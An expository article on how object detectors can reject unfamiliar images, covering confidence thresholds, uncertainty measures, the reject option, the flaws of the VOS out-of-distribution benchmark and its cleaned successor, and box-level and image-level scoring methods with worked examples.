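# Rejecting unfamiliar images in object detection: uncertainty estimates and confidence thresholds

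## Detections, confidence thresholds and the option to reject an image

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding the objects in an image and naming them. An object detector is a neural network, with some code around it, that takes an image and returns a list of detections. Each detection has a rectangle (the box), a class label such as "car" or "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers fix the list of classes in advance and train the network on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes by hand. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians, and biologists use them to count animals.

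The list of classes is fixed after training, but the detector may receive images unlike those it was trained on. Given a photograph of a coral reef, a detector for street scenes still processes it as usual and may draw a box labelled "car" around a rock. One remedy is a confidence threshold, which discards every box that scores below a chosen value, though the system still accepts the image. The other is image rejection, in which the system abstains on the whole image, returning no detections and reporting that it abstained. Image rejection requires a measure of how unfamiliar or unreadable the image is, which a standard detector does not provide.

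### From raw boxes to a final list

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) describes the conventional detector as a network that produces raw boxes, followed by a post-processing routine that removes some of them.

Given a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the network proposes hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes and gives each one a probability for every class. A box around the dog might get 0.91 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.04 for "background", the label for regions that contain none of the listed objects. The highest class probability usually serves as the confidence score, although some recent detectors multiply it by an estimate of how well the box fits the object.

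The routine first removes the boxes that the network has assigned to the background. Several boxes will still surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the boxes that heavily overlap it. Finally, the routine caps the number of boxes, at 100 for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

COCO's validation images contain 7.3 labelled objects on average, but Oksuz and colleagues found that ATSS, a widely used detector, returned an average of 86.4 boxes per image. In the photograph of the dog and the bicycle, two boxes might be right and eighty might be weak guesses about shadows and spokes. A confidence threshold removes most of these weak guesses. The thresholds that best balanced false boxes, missed objects and badly placed boxes were about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, an older design. At those thresholds, each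 detector kept about six boxes per image. Engineers have to set the threshold separately for each detector, because a score of 0.5 is fairly strong for ATSS but too low to keep for Faster R-CNN.

### Average precision and the surplus boxes

Detectors return so many low-confidence boxes partly because the standard accuracy measure, average precision (AP), does not penalize them. A box is correct if its label is right and it overlaps the box around a real object enough, which usually means that the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. To compute AP, an evaluator sorts all boxes of a class from highest to lowest confidence and recalculates precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, and the published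 figure is usually an average over classes.

Suppose the test images contain two dogs, and the detector returns three "dog" boxes: a correct one at 0.95, a wrong one at 0.80 and a correct one at 0.60. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. The second box lowers precision to 1/2 and leaves recall unchanged. The third raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1. AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Fifty more wrong boxes at a score of 0.01 would lower the final precision to 2/53, but AP would stay at 0.83 because recall has already reached 1 and the extra boxes don't change the area.

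When Oksuz and colleagues filled the unused places in each image's list of detections with one-pixel dummy boxes, each with a random class and a score of zero, AP did not change. According to *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023), adding many low-confidence duplicates, each shifted slightly from the original, generally raises AP.

So a developer trying to improve AP has no reason to suppress low-confidence boxes, and AP is a poor guide to where the threshold should go. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice as picking the threshold that gives the highest AP on familiar test images. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Oksuz and colleagues, in which AP was highest with no threshold. Oksuz and colleagues instead chose their thresholds using the localisation-recall-precision error, which counts every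 false box as an error.

AP also depends on the test set, and the usual test sets contain only familiar images, so a high AP is no evidence of how a detector will handle an unfamiliar image such as the coral reef.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, the image shows something new, such as an object of a class absent from training. Under covariate shift, the image shows familiar objects whose appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with a system that is deployed at night. Degradation is covariate shift in image quality, such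 as blur, noise, fog or heavy compression.

Under pure semantic shift, every label the detector can give is wrong, so it clearly should abstain. Researchers disagree about how to treat degraded images. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) follow a common convention and count altered images of known classes as in-distribution, because a good classifier should cope with them. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) aim to detect the degradation itself, because in their view many detector failures come from a gradual loss of image quality rather than from new objects. A method that flags foggy images as out-of-distribution (OOD) scores worse under the first convention and better under the second, so two papers can both report success at "OOD detection" for methods that respond in opposite ways to the same foggy image.

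It also matters whether unfamiliar inputs closely resemble the training data (near-OOD) or barely resemble it (far-OOD). For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists other everyday classes as near, and handwritten digits or house numbers as far. For detectors, Montoya and colleagues start from Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes that include dogs, cats, horses and televisions, and count foxes, bears, zebras and laptops as near. They sorted their images partly by eye, so the boundary is a matter of judgement. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that far-OOD sets usually differ from the training data in general appearance as well as content, which makes them easier to separate. Good results on far-OOD images are therefore weak evidence that a method can reject near-OOD ones.

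Unlike a classifier, a detector has to handle images that may be only partly familiar, such as a photograph of three cars and a moose when moose is not a known class. Oksuz and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by counting an image as OOD only if it contained no object of any known class.

### Where an uncertainty estimate can come from

The uncertainty estimate that needs the least computation is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the confidence score. It uses one probability and ignores how the rest is spread. Entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over all classes, uses every class's probability. For example, one box might have 0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat", while another has 0.5 for "dog" and 0.1 for each of five other classes. Both have a top probability of 0.5, but their entropies (in natural logarithms) are 0.69 and 1.50, because the second box's probability is spread over more classes.

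Neither number indicates why the network is unsure. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) uses the common distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and which more training data could reduce. Unfamiliar objects mainly cause epistemic uncertainty. One can isolate it by looking for disagreement between several predictions on the same image.

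Dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, can produce several predictions for the same image without training more than one network. If an engineer leaves dropout on after training and passes an image through the network twenty times, the outputs differ slightly, and their spread can be measured. A deep ensemble instead uses several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting points. If one network assigns a probability of 1 to "dog" and another assigns 1 to "cat", the average of their predictions has high entropy while each prediction alone has none, and that gap measures their disagreement. If both assign 0.5 to each class, the gap is zero, and the image itself is ambiguous. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles as the standard for other methods to match, though they take about five times as much computation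 as a single model. They find that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because the networks produced by switching off units are too similar.

Some detectors also predict a variance for the coordinates of each box. For the left edge, for example, the network outputs a most likely position and a spread around it, and training penalises a narrow spread around a wrong position. The variance reflects uncertainty about where an object ends, such as when a dog is half hidden behind a hedge, but not necessarily about what the object is.

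Another way to estimate uncertainty is to measure distance in feature space. The network turns an image into a long vector of numbers, its features, from which the last layers compute the predictions. One can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image is from them, for example from its nearest neighbours or from the centre of each class. This takes only one pass through the network. The method fails if the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same region as familiar ones, and Gillis and Trappenberg caution that its reliability varies with architecture and training. It is useful for rejecting images because it can apply to the whole image, even if there are no boxes. The other estimates apply to single boxes, so one has to choose how to combine them into one uncertainty for the image.

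Calibration rescales a detector's confidence scores so that, on familiar data, predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. On shifted data, a prediction can be wrong despite a high calibrated score, so a calibrated detector still needs a way to reject unfamiliar images.

### The option to abstain

The reject option is older than any of these networks. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let a character-reading machine reject an input instead of identifying it as a character, and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the error and rejection rates.

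Chow's rule is to answer only when the expected penalty for answering is lower than the penalty for rejecting. If a mistake has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of *c*, and the most likely class has probability *p*, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*. The system therefore answers when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which *c* is 0.2, so the system answers only when *p* exceeds 0.8. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96.

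The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, but they may be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs on which the model cannot reliably recover the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. According to the paper, ordinary classifiers support only ambiguity rejection, because they learn to tell classes apart but not which inputs are common. Taken strictly, this would rule out using a detector's own confidence scores to reject unfamiliar images. Detectors may be a partial exception, since their training includes vast numbers of background regions that belong to no class.

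Two quantities describe any system that can reject inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is its error rate on those accepted inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 120 of 1,000 images wrong, an error rate of 12%. With a reject option, it turns away 200 images and makes 40 mistakes on the other 800, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The 200 rejected images include 80 it would have got wrong and 120 it would have got right. Because a system can lower its selective risk by rejecting more images, neither figure means much without the other.

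Rejecting some images to reduce errors can work well on real data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a large image-classification test. Their network answered on 60% of the images, and for those images its five best guesses left out the right label only 2% of the time. The value of a rejection depends on what happens next. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car that can slow down or stop in dense fog and a doubtful tumour scan that goes to a radiologist.

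A classifier gives one answer per image, so withholding the answer is the same as rejecting the image. A model that gives many outputs per image can withhold some of them or reject the whole image. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) argues that, in segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, deferring whole images is cleaner but discards good predictions along with bad ones. The same holds for bounding boxes. A detector that rejects the photograph of three cars and a moose loses three correct car detections.

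### Scoring the separation of familiar from unfamiliar

Most experiments on unfamiliar images report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a random ID input; 100% is perfect separation and 50% is no better than guessing. Another measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. With ID inputs as positives, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Some studies, including one by Becker and colleagues, treat the shifted inputs as positives instead, which does not change the AUROC but does change what FPR95 measures.

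In a hypothetical set of 20 familiar images, 18 have uncertainties below 0.30, one has 0.45 and one has 0.75. Of ten unfamiliar images, two have uncertainties of 0.40, five have 0.60 and three have 0.90. The unfamiliar image has the higher uncertainty in 36 + 95 + 60 = 191 of the 200 possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 95.5%. Accepting 19 of the 20 familiar images, or 95%, requires a threshold of 0.45. That threshold also accepts two of the ten unfamiliar images, so the FPR95 is 20%.

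If the score of a single familiar image changes from 0.45 to 0.65, the AUROC falls only to 93%, but the threshold has to rise to 0.65. Seven unfamiliar images then pass, and FPR95 jumps to 70%. A system can therefore have an AUROC above 90% and still let most unfamiliar images through at the threshold its operators would want.

Both figures also fail to measure whether the answers on accepted inputs are right. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) tested this on fetal ultrasound. Uncertainty from models trained to recognise the scanner separated unfamiliar images better, especially when the shift was in image characteristics. But when the task was to name the anatomical plane and abstain on doubtful scans, those models did worse than models trained on the planes.

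### An empty list of boxes

When no box passes the confidence threshold, a detector returns an empty list. In a driving scene, the list is the same whether the road is clear, fog has hidden the traffic, or an object outside the detector's classes is blocking the lane. Empty lists are common. When Montoya and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes on pictures meant to show only unfamiliar objects, 59% of the pictures in one set produced no box above the threshold. Becker and colleagues describe the same outcome for badly degraded images, where a network can predict with high confidence that no objects are present. They conclude that "the absence of detections does not imply reliable perception".

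No setting of the confidence threshold can resolve this. Raising it produces more empty lists, and lowering it brings back the guesses about shadows and spokes. Oksuz and colleagues add one value to the output, 1 for an accepted image and 0 for a rejected one. An empty list with a 1 means the detector found none of the objects it is meant to detect, though it may have missed some. If the value is 0, the empty list gives no information about the scene, and a person or another sensor has to look.

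## Judging single boxes: the VOS benchmark and its faults

A system can judge each box separately instead of rejecting the whole image. For the photograph of three cars and a moose, this keeps the cars and removes only the box around the moose. A confidence threshold isn't enough for this, because a detector for driving scenes can give a moose a high confidence score. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for judging boxes, called virtual outlier synthesis, and a benchmark to measure how well it works. Later papers adopted the benchmark as the standard, and several have since found serious faults in it.

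### How virtual outlier synthesis works

An ordinary detector is trained without examples of objects it should reject. Collecting such examples is expensive, and it is hard to train a generator that produces convincing images of them. VOS therefore creates its examples in feature space, as lists of numbers that don't come from any image.

For every labelled object in the training images, the network computes a feature vector in the layer just before its class outputs. VOS stores recent vectors for each class, up to 1,000 for Pascal VOC, and computes their mean. It also computes one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, which describes how the vectors spread around their means. The mean and covariance define a Gaussian distribution for each class, which is densest at the class mean and thins out with distance.

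VOS next draws 10,000 random points from each cloud and keeps only the least likely one. For "dog", this virtual outlier lies at the outer edge of the dog cloud, where real dogs are very rare. When Du and colleagues kept ten points per class instead of one, the AUROC in their tuning runs fell from 83% to 74%, presumably because some of the extra points were too much like real objects.

The last step trains the network to separate real objects from virtual outliers. The final layer turns a feature vector into one raw output *f*ₖ per class, and VOS combines these outputs into a number called the energy:

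*E* = −log Σₖ *w*ₖ exp(*f*ₖ)

The network learns the weights *w*ₖ along with its other parameters. Energy is low when at least one class output is large. With two classes and weights of 1, a box with outputs of 5 and 1 has an energy of −5.02, while a box with outputs of 1 and −3 has an energy of −1.02. The usual conversion to probabilities depends only on the difference between the outputs, so both boxes get a confidence of 0.98, even though neither output is large for the second box.

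A small extra network converts the energy into a probability that the object belongs to a known class. An additional loss term raises this probability for real objects and lowers it for virtual outliers. VOS adds this term for the last third of training, once the class clusters have separated, and gives it a weight of 0.1 relative to the ordinary detection loss. A much larger weight made the detector worse.

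### The benchmark and the 2022 results

Du and colleagues trained one set of detectors on Pascal VOC and another on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes with ten classes such as car, pedestrian and traffic light. For unfamiliar images, they took subsets of COCO and OpenImages, a larger collection of labelled photographs, and removed images that showed a known class. This left 930 COCO images for the Pascal VOC detectors, 1,880 for the BDD100K detectors, and 1,761 OpenImages photographs for both.

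The VOS benchmark labels each box by the dataset its image comes from, regardless of what the box contains. Every box above the confidence threshold counts as ID if it comes from a Pascal VOC or BDD100K validation image, and as OOD if it comes from the COCO or OpenImages subsets. AUROC and FPR95 then measure how well a score separates the two groups.

With Pascal VOC as the familiar data and COCO as the unfamiliar data, ranking boxes by their highest class probability gave an AUROC of 83.5% and an FPR95 of 71.0%. VOS raised the AUROC to 88.7% and lowered the FPR95 to 47.5%. With BDD100K as the familiar data and COCO again as the unfamiliar data, VOS raised the AUROC from 75.9% to 86.9% and lowered the FPR95 from 80.9% to 44.3%. Average precision on familiar images stayed almost the same. VOS beat every other method in the comparison on both datasets, but nearly half of the boxes on unfamiliar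 COCO photographs still passed as known objects.

The virtual outliers account for less than half of the gain on Pascal VOC. Using the energy score on a detector with ordinary training lowered the FPR95 from 71.0% to 56.9%, and training on virtual outliers lowered it by a further 9.4 points.

The benchmark also does not match the argument for it. Du and colleagues prefer to judge boxes because an image can be unfamiliar in one region and familiar in the rest, but they chose unfamiliar images that contain no known objects. The test therefore never includes a case like the moose among three cars, which some 2026 methods for street scenes address directly. A method could score perfectly by recognising COCO photographs as a whole and giving every box in them a high uncertainty.

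### Known objects among the unknown ones

The scoring rule is only valid if the unfamiliar images contain no known object. Du and colleagues checked the images by hand, but many known objects remained. Montoya and colleagues counted 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, a Pascal VOC class. The tables remained because images in COCO and OpenImages often have labels for the pizza, the fork and the wine glass but not for the table under them.

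In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) searched the OpenImages subset with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes. They found 220 known objects in 104 images, about 6% of the subset. These objects made up around 13% of everything the Pascal VOC and BDD100K detectors found in the set. Removing the 104 images lowered the FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

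This error penalises good detectors. If a detector correctly finds a car in an "unfamiliar" photograph and the filter correctly accepts it, the benchmark counts the detection as a mistake. A detector that finds 90% of the 220 known objects can have 198 correct detections counted as mistakes, compared with only 110 for a detector that finds half of the objects.

The opposite error occurs in the familiar images. Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of the Pascal VOC validation images and 16.5% of the BDD100K ones contain at least one object of an unknown class. These objects include camels and penguins. If the detector labels a camel "horse" and the filter flags the box, the benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm.

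Such false alarms loosen the threshold for every other box, because the evaluator sets it so that 95% of the boxes on familiar images pass. If 30 of 1,000 boxes surround camels and penguins and have the highest uncertainties, they make up 30 of the 50 boxes the filter can reject, leaving only 20 others. With correct labels, the filter could reject all 30 animals and another 48 boxes, or 5% of the remaining 970. The threshold would be stricter, so fewer unfamiliar boxes would pass.

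The effect could be large. In the estimate for Pascal VOC, unknown objects make up 746 of about 13,400 objects, or 5.6%. If the detector boxed them as often as it boxes known objects, a perfect filter's correct rejections alone would exceed its 5% allowance.

The third problem Wu and colleagues name is familiar objects that look odd, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Without these outliers, the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour filter on Pascal VOC fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. This is harder to call a fault of the benchmark, because the objects do belong to familiar classes and a deployed detector will meet some like them, so the lower figure is for an easier task.

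### Images without a box

A filter that judges boxes cannot assess a picture for which the detector returns none. The driving detector returned no box for 59% of the OpenImages pictures, so AUROC and FPR95 described only the other 41%. It returned none for 45% of the COCO pictures, and the Pascal VOC detector returned none for 27% of the OpenImages pictures and 36% of the COCO pictures. Training with VOS lowered each of these shares by three to six percentage points.

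Neither metric penalises a detector for missing an object. A detector could overlook 99 of 100 camels on a road, draw a box labelled "horse" around the last one, and still get an AUROC of 100% if that box has the highest uncertainty of all. The box doesn't have to be on a camel. Montoya and colleagues show a case in which the detector misses the camels and draws a "car" box elsewhere in the picture, and a filter that flags the "car" gets full credit.

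Du and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They said they wanted every object the detector reports to belong to a known class, and that finding unknown objects was not their focus. That aim is reasonable for a system that only has to avoid false reports, but a car that has to brake for a camel also needs to detect objects outside the known classes.

### Unlabelled objects in the background

Oksuz and colleagues object to asking whether a single box contains an unfamiliar object. Pascal VOC's annotators drew boxes around objects from 20 classes. Everything else in those photographs, such as street lamps and coffee cups, has no label, so the network learns to treat it as background.

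If a filter flags a box around a street lamp as unfamiliar, the flag is wrong if street lamps appeared in hundreds of training photographs and right if they appeared in none. Checking this would require a label on every pixel of every training image, which detection datasets don't have. Oksuz and colleagues therefore scored whole images rather than single boxes in their own experiments.

Better data and metrics might be enough to fix the benchmark. A revised version could remove the people and dining tables, use the existing labels of the unknown objects, and count how many of those objects the system finds. Nobody would have to judge detections of unlabelled objects such as street lamps, because the test would cover only labelled ones. Montoya and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, FindMeIfYouCan, and its results can be used to check whether these changes are enough.

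### The cleaned benchmark

Montoya and colleagues first removed images whose labels named a known class, then checked the rest by hand for known objects that had not been labelled. For Pascal VOC, they divided the remaining images into near and far sets and added new photographs to both. For BDD100K, they only removed images with people. They call these sets "farther" because, by a measure of visual similarity, they are further from the driving scenes than the near and far sets are from Pascal VOC. The six sets contain 7,767 images.

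They kept AUROC and FPR95 and added metrics from open-set detection, a neighbouring field where the detector must find unknown objects as well as known ones. For each labelled unknown object, the system may flag a box on it as unknown, leave a known label on that box, or draw no box that overlaps the object enough to count. The unknown recall is the share of objects with the first outcome, and the normalised open-set error is the share with the second. The remainder is roughly the share that the detector ignored.

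The results for a Faster R-CNN trained and scored with VOS were as follows, in per cent. The last column is the remainder.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Flagged as unknown | Left with a known label | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 90.0 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 54.9 |
| COCO, far | 89.1 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 79.1 |
| COCO, farther | 84.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 93.5 |
| OpenImages, near | 84.4 | 12.8 | 22.3 | 64.9 |
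| OpenImages, far | 86.0 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 86.6 |
| OpenImages, farther | 88.1 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 93.8 |

On OpenImages, the AUROC improves from the near set to the farther set, while the share of ignored objects rises from 65% to 94%. An evaluator who saw only the AUROC would conclude that the system handles the farther objects best, even though it almost never finds them. The contrast is even sharper for a different score, based on distances in an earlier layer of a standard Faster R-CNN, which reached an AUROC of 97.7% on the farther set but flagged only 3.4% of the labelled unknown objects.

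On average across detectors, the methods flagged about 14% of unknown objects in the near sets. In the farther sets, methods that use class outputs flagged about 3%, and methods that use only internal features flagged about 9%. Objects that resemble a known class are easier to find, probably because the detector has learned to detect similar shapes, but they are also more likely to keep a wrong label. For example, a detector tends to draw a box around a zebra but may label it "horse".

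Comparing the far and farther results requires some caution because the detectors differ as well as the objects. The near and far results come from detectors trained on 20 everyday classes, and the farther results come from detectors trained on ten traffic classes. A driving detector may ignore a pizza because it was trained on road scenes, not because a pizza is especially unlike a car.

Only RT-DETR, a newer detector, breaks the pattern. With a distance-based score, it flagged as unknown 22.8% of the COCO objects in the near set, 6.6% in the far set and 25.0% in the farther set. Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR already trained on COCO, so the network had learned to detect zebras and pizzas as named classes before it was retrained on other classes. It is doubtful that such objects were unfamiliar to it.

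The reply to Oksuz and colleagues is about half right. Cleaning removes the mislabelled people and tables, and the added metrics expose the ignored objects, which were the larger problem. But the new metrics depend on incomplete labels, as Montoya and colleagues acknowledge. In the farther COCO set, only 27% of the boxes that VOS flagged as unknown lay on a labelled unknown object. The other 73% may have covered an unlabelled object or nothing in particular, and the metric counts both as errors.

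The labelled objects raise the same difficulty. The near set for Pascal VOC includes cups, forks and bowls, which Montoya and colleagues list as similar to "dining table". The training photographs of dining tables very likely also show unlabelled cups and forks. A detector that ignores a cup is doing what it was trained to do, but the benchmark counts the cup as a missed unknown object. The cleaned benchmark gives a usable measure of how many labelled objects from other classes a system flags, but it can't establish that those objects were unfamiliar to the network.

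### Fine-tuning on similar objects

Wu and colleagues also tried to stop the detector from producing the false boxes. They first built two test sets, one near and one far, each with 1,000 OpenImages photographs. To keep out known classes, they checked each candidate photograph with a second detector, which can search for any class named in words, and discarded the photograph if the detector found a known class.

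On these 2,000 images, a YOLOv10 detector for driving scenes drew 1,367 boxes, all of which count as false because the images should contain no known object. A nearest-neighbour filter, which compares each box's features with stored features of familiar objects, reduced the number to 734. More than half of the false boxes therefore passed, even on clean data.

To reduce these false boxes, Wu and colleagues collected about 2,000 photographs of objects that resemble the known classes but do not belong to them. They then trained the detector for 20 more passes over its original data and these photographs, treating every object in the new photographs as background. This cut the number of false boxes by 84%, to 218. Adding the nearest-neighbour filter brought the number down to 127, the 91% reduction in their headline result. Average precision on familiar images dropped by about one point.

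Fine-tuning and the filter together also worked on other detectors, though less evenly, reducing false boxes by 72% to 91% across three detector designs and two training sets. Fine-tuning alone removed only 39% of the false boxes that the RT-DETR model trained on Pascal VOC produced on the far images. Wu and colleagues monitored the counts on the test images during fine-tuning before choosing which version of the YOLO model to keep, which may make its results look slightly better than they are.

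Fine-tuning can also correct a specific fault after deployment. The driving detector often labelled horses as pedestrians. After it was fine-tuned on 100 photographs of horses, its false pedestrian detections on 900 other horse photographs fell from over 1,000 to about 300.

Some errors remained after both fine-tuning and the filter. The Pascal VOC detector still labelled a white tiger cub "cat" and a monkey on grass "bird". Wu and colleagues traced many false "bird" labels to green, leafy backgrounds, where the network responded to the vegetation rather than the animal.

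Whether fine-tuning counts as progress depends on what the system is for. The ideal number of boxes on an unfamiliar image is zero under Wu and colleagues' measure, but Montoya and colleagues count an unknown object without a box as a failure. When fine-tuning removes a false "pedestrian" box from a horse, the system gives no sign that anything is there. This is an improvement for a program that counts pedestrians, but it could be worse than the wrong label for a self-driving car, which would at least brake for a pedestrian.

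### Comparing boxes of the same kind

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, November 2026) improves the filter without changing the detector. It applies a statistical test to each box. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the box covers an object of a known class. The test rejects this assumption if the box's score would be very rare among boxes on known objects.

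Whether a distance is unusual depends on the box. Small boxes contain few pixels, and boxes at the edge of the picture often show only part of an object, so their features lie far from the class averages even when the object is familiar. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example. Familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and the average for unfamiliar objects is 2 higher in each case. A single threshold that accepts 95% of familiar boxes must be 11.3, which rejects 10% of the familiar small boxes and practically none of the unfamiliar large ones. Comparing each box only with others of its own size raises the AUROC from 71% to 92% without changing the distances.

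The PLUM method takes the features inside a box from the last stage of the backbone, the general-purpose part of the network before the layers devoted to the known classes. It scales the feature vector to length 1 and measures its distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how the features normally vary. It then sorts boxes into eight groups, by four size levels and by whether the box touches the edge of the image, and corrects for the remaining effect of size within each group.

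Finally, PLUM ranks the box among *n* reference boxes from the same group, taken from the training images. If *m* of them look at least as unfamiliar, the box gets the value (1 + *m*)/(*n* + 1). In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, but PLUM gave that box a value of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse. A system that rejects every box below 0.05 will wrongly reject, on average, at most 5% of familiar boxes in each group, if new familiar boxes resemble the reference boxes.

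That condition doesn't hold exactly, because the detector has already seen the reference images, but the measured rates were close to 5%. With PLUM, the share of familiar BDD100K boxes wrongly rejected at the 5% level ranged from 2.6% to 5.8% across the groups. With one common ranking for all boxes, it ranged from 0% to 36.6%.

On the VOS benchmark, PLUM had the highest AUROC among the compared methods that use no model other than the detector. With Pascal VOC as the familiar data, its AUROC was 91.5% on COCO and 94.5% on OpenImages, compared with 89.6% and 85.7% for VOS. With BDD100K as the familiar data, PLUM reached 95.1% and 97.5%, compared with 86.5% and 88.7% for VOS. Its FPR95 with BDD100K as the familiar data and OpenImages as the unfamiliar data was 13.9%, compared with 37.0% for VOS. PLUM needs no training or second pass through the network.

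Both the grouping and the choice of layer mattered. On Pascal VOC, the grouped ranking raised the AUROC of the backbone features from 74% to 93%. The same ranking on features from the layer just before the class outputs, where VOS places its virtual outliers, reached only 65%. Lee and colleagues explain that layers built to separate the known classes don't need to keep the details that distinguish a giraffe from all of them.

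They also tested whether a score responds to the object or to the photograph around it. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size on an empty part of the same image. A score that depends only on objects should not separate empty patches of familiar images from empty patches of unfamiliar ones, so its AUROC should be 50%. The AUROC of SAFE, a 2023 method that trains a small network on the detector's internal features, was 21 to 44 points away from 50%. When the familiar objects came from COCO photographs instead of Pascal VOC, SAFE's AUROC on the actual task fell by 28 points. SAFE had largely learned to recognise which collection a photograph came from, which raised its scores on the VOS benchmark.

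On empty patches, PLUM stayed within 6 points of 50% in three of the four combinations of datasets. In the fourth, Pascal VOC with OpenImages, it reached 73.5%, so part of its 94.5% there comes from the photographs rather than the objects. The position of a box also carries information about the dataset. With another detector, Deformable DETR, 2.7% of the boxes on BDD100K images touched the edge of the picture, compared with about a third of those on the unfamiliar images. A filter that used only whether a box touched the edge would have an AUROC of about 65%.

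Lee and colleagues used the original image sets, so they still counted people and dining tables as unknown objects and left out every image without a box. The 97.5% for BDD100K with OpenImages is based on 1,312 boxes, fewer than one per photograph in the set.

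## Scoring a whole image: the self-aware detection experiments of 2023

Oksuz and colleagues avoided the problems of box-level tests by scoring whole images. They computed an uncertainty for each box, combined these into one score per image, and measured how well the score separated images with known objects from images without any. They chose the mean top-3 uncertainty, which averages one minus the confidence over the three most confident boxes and needs no change to the detector. Its AUROC was 94% to 95% on everyday photographs and over 97% on driving scenes, but these figures depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the test contains.

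### Measuring the uncertainty of one box

The experiments compared six measures, three of which use the class outputs. One minus confidence uses the final score of a box, and entropy uses its class probabilities before post-processing. The Dempster-Shafer measure, named after a mathematical theory of evidence, uses the raw outputs *s*ⱼ that the network later converts into probabilities:

*DS* = *C* / (*C* + Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ))

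Here *C* is the number of class outputs. Large outputs count as evidence, so *DS* is close to 0 if at least one output is very large and close to 1 if all are strongly negative.

The other three measures need a detector that predicts a variance for each of the four numbers that define a box. These variances form a covariance matrix *V*. Its determinant is the product of the four variances, its trace is their sum, and the entropy of the predicted box is 2 + 2 ln(2π) + ½ ln(det *V*). For variances of 4, 4, 9 and 9, the determinant is 1,296, the trace is 26 and the entropy is about 9.26. The entropy increases with the determinant, so the two always rank single boxes in the same order and can give different results only after averaging over several boxes.

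### Combining the boxes into one number

Oksuz and colleagues tried adding up the uncertainties of all boxes, averaging them, taking the minimum, and averaging only the *m* smallest, with *m* set to 2, 3 or 5. The minimum is the uncertainty of the most confident box.

In a presentation of the work, Oksuz and colleagues show an image for which a Faster R-CNN for driving scenes returned only three boxes, all labelled "vehicle", with confidence scores of 0.45, 0.11 and 0.06. Subtracting each score from one gives 0.55, 0.89 and 0.94. In an invented street scene, for comparison, the detector finds five cars at 0.95 each and adds 25 weak guesses at 0.10 each.

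| Rule | Three weak boxes | Five cars and 25 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.38 | 22.75 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Mean of the 3 smallest | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The detector should accept the street scene, but that image's sum is almost ten times as high as the other's because every weak guess adds 0.90. The means are nearly equal because the 25 weak guesses outnumber the five cars. Only the rules that ignore most of the boxes separate the two images clearly.

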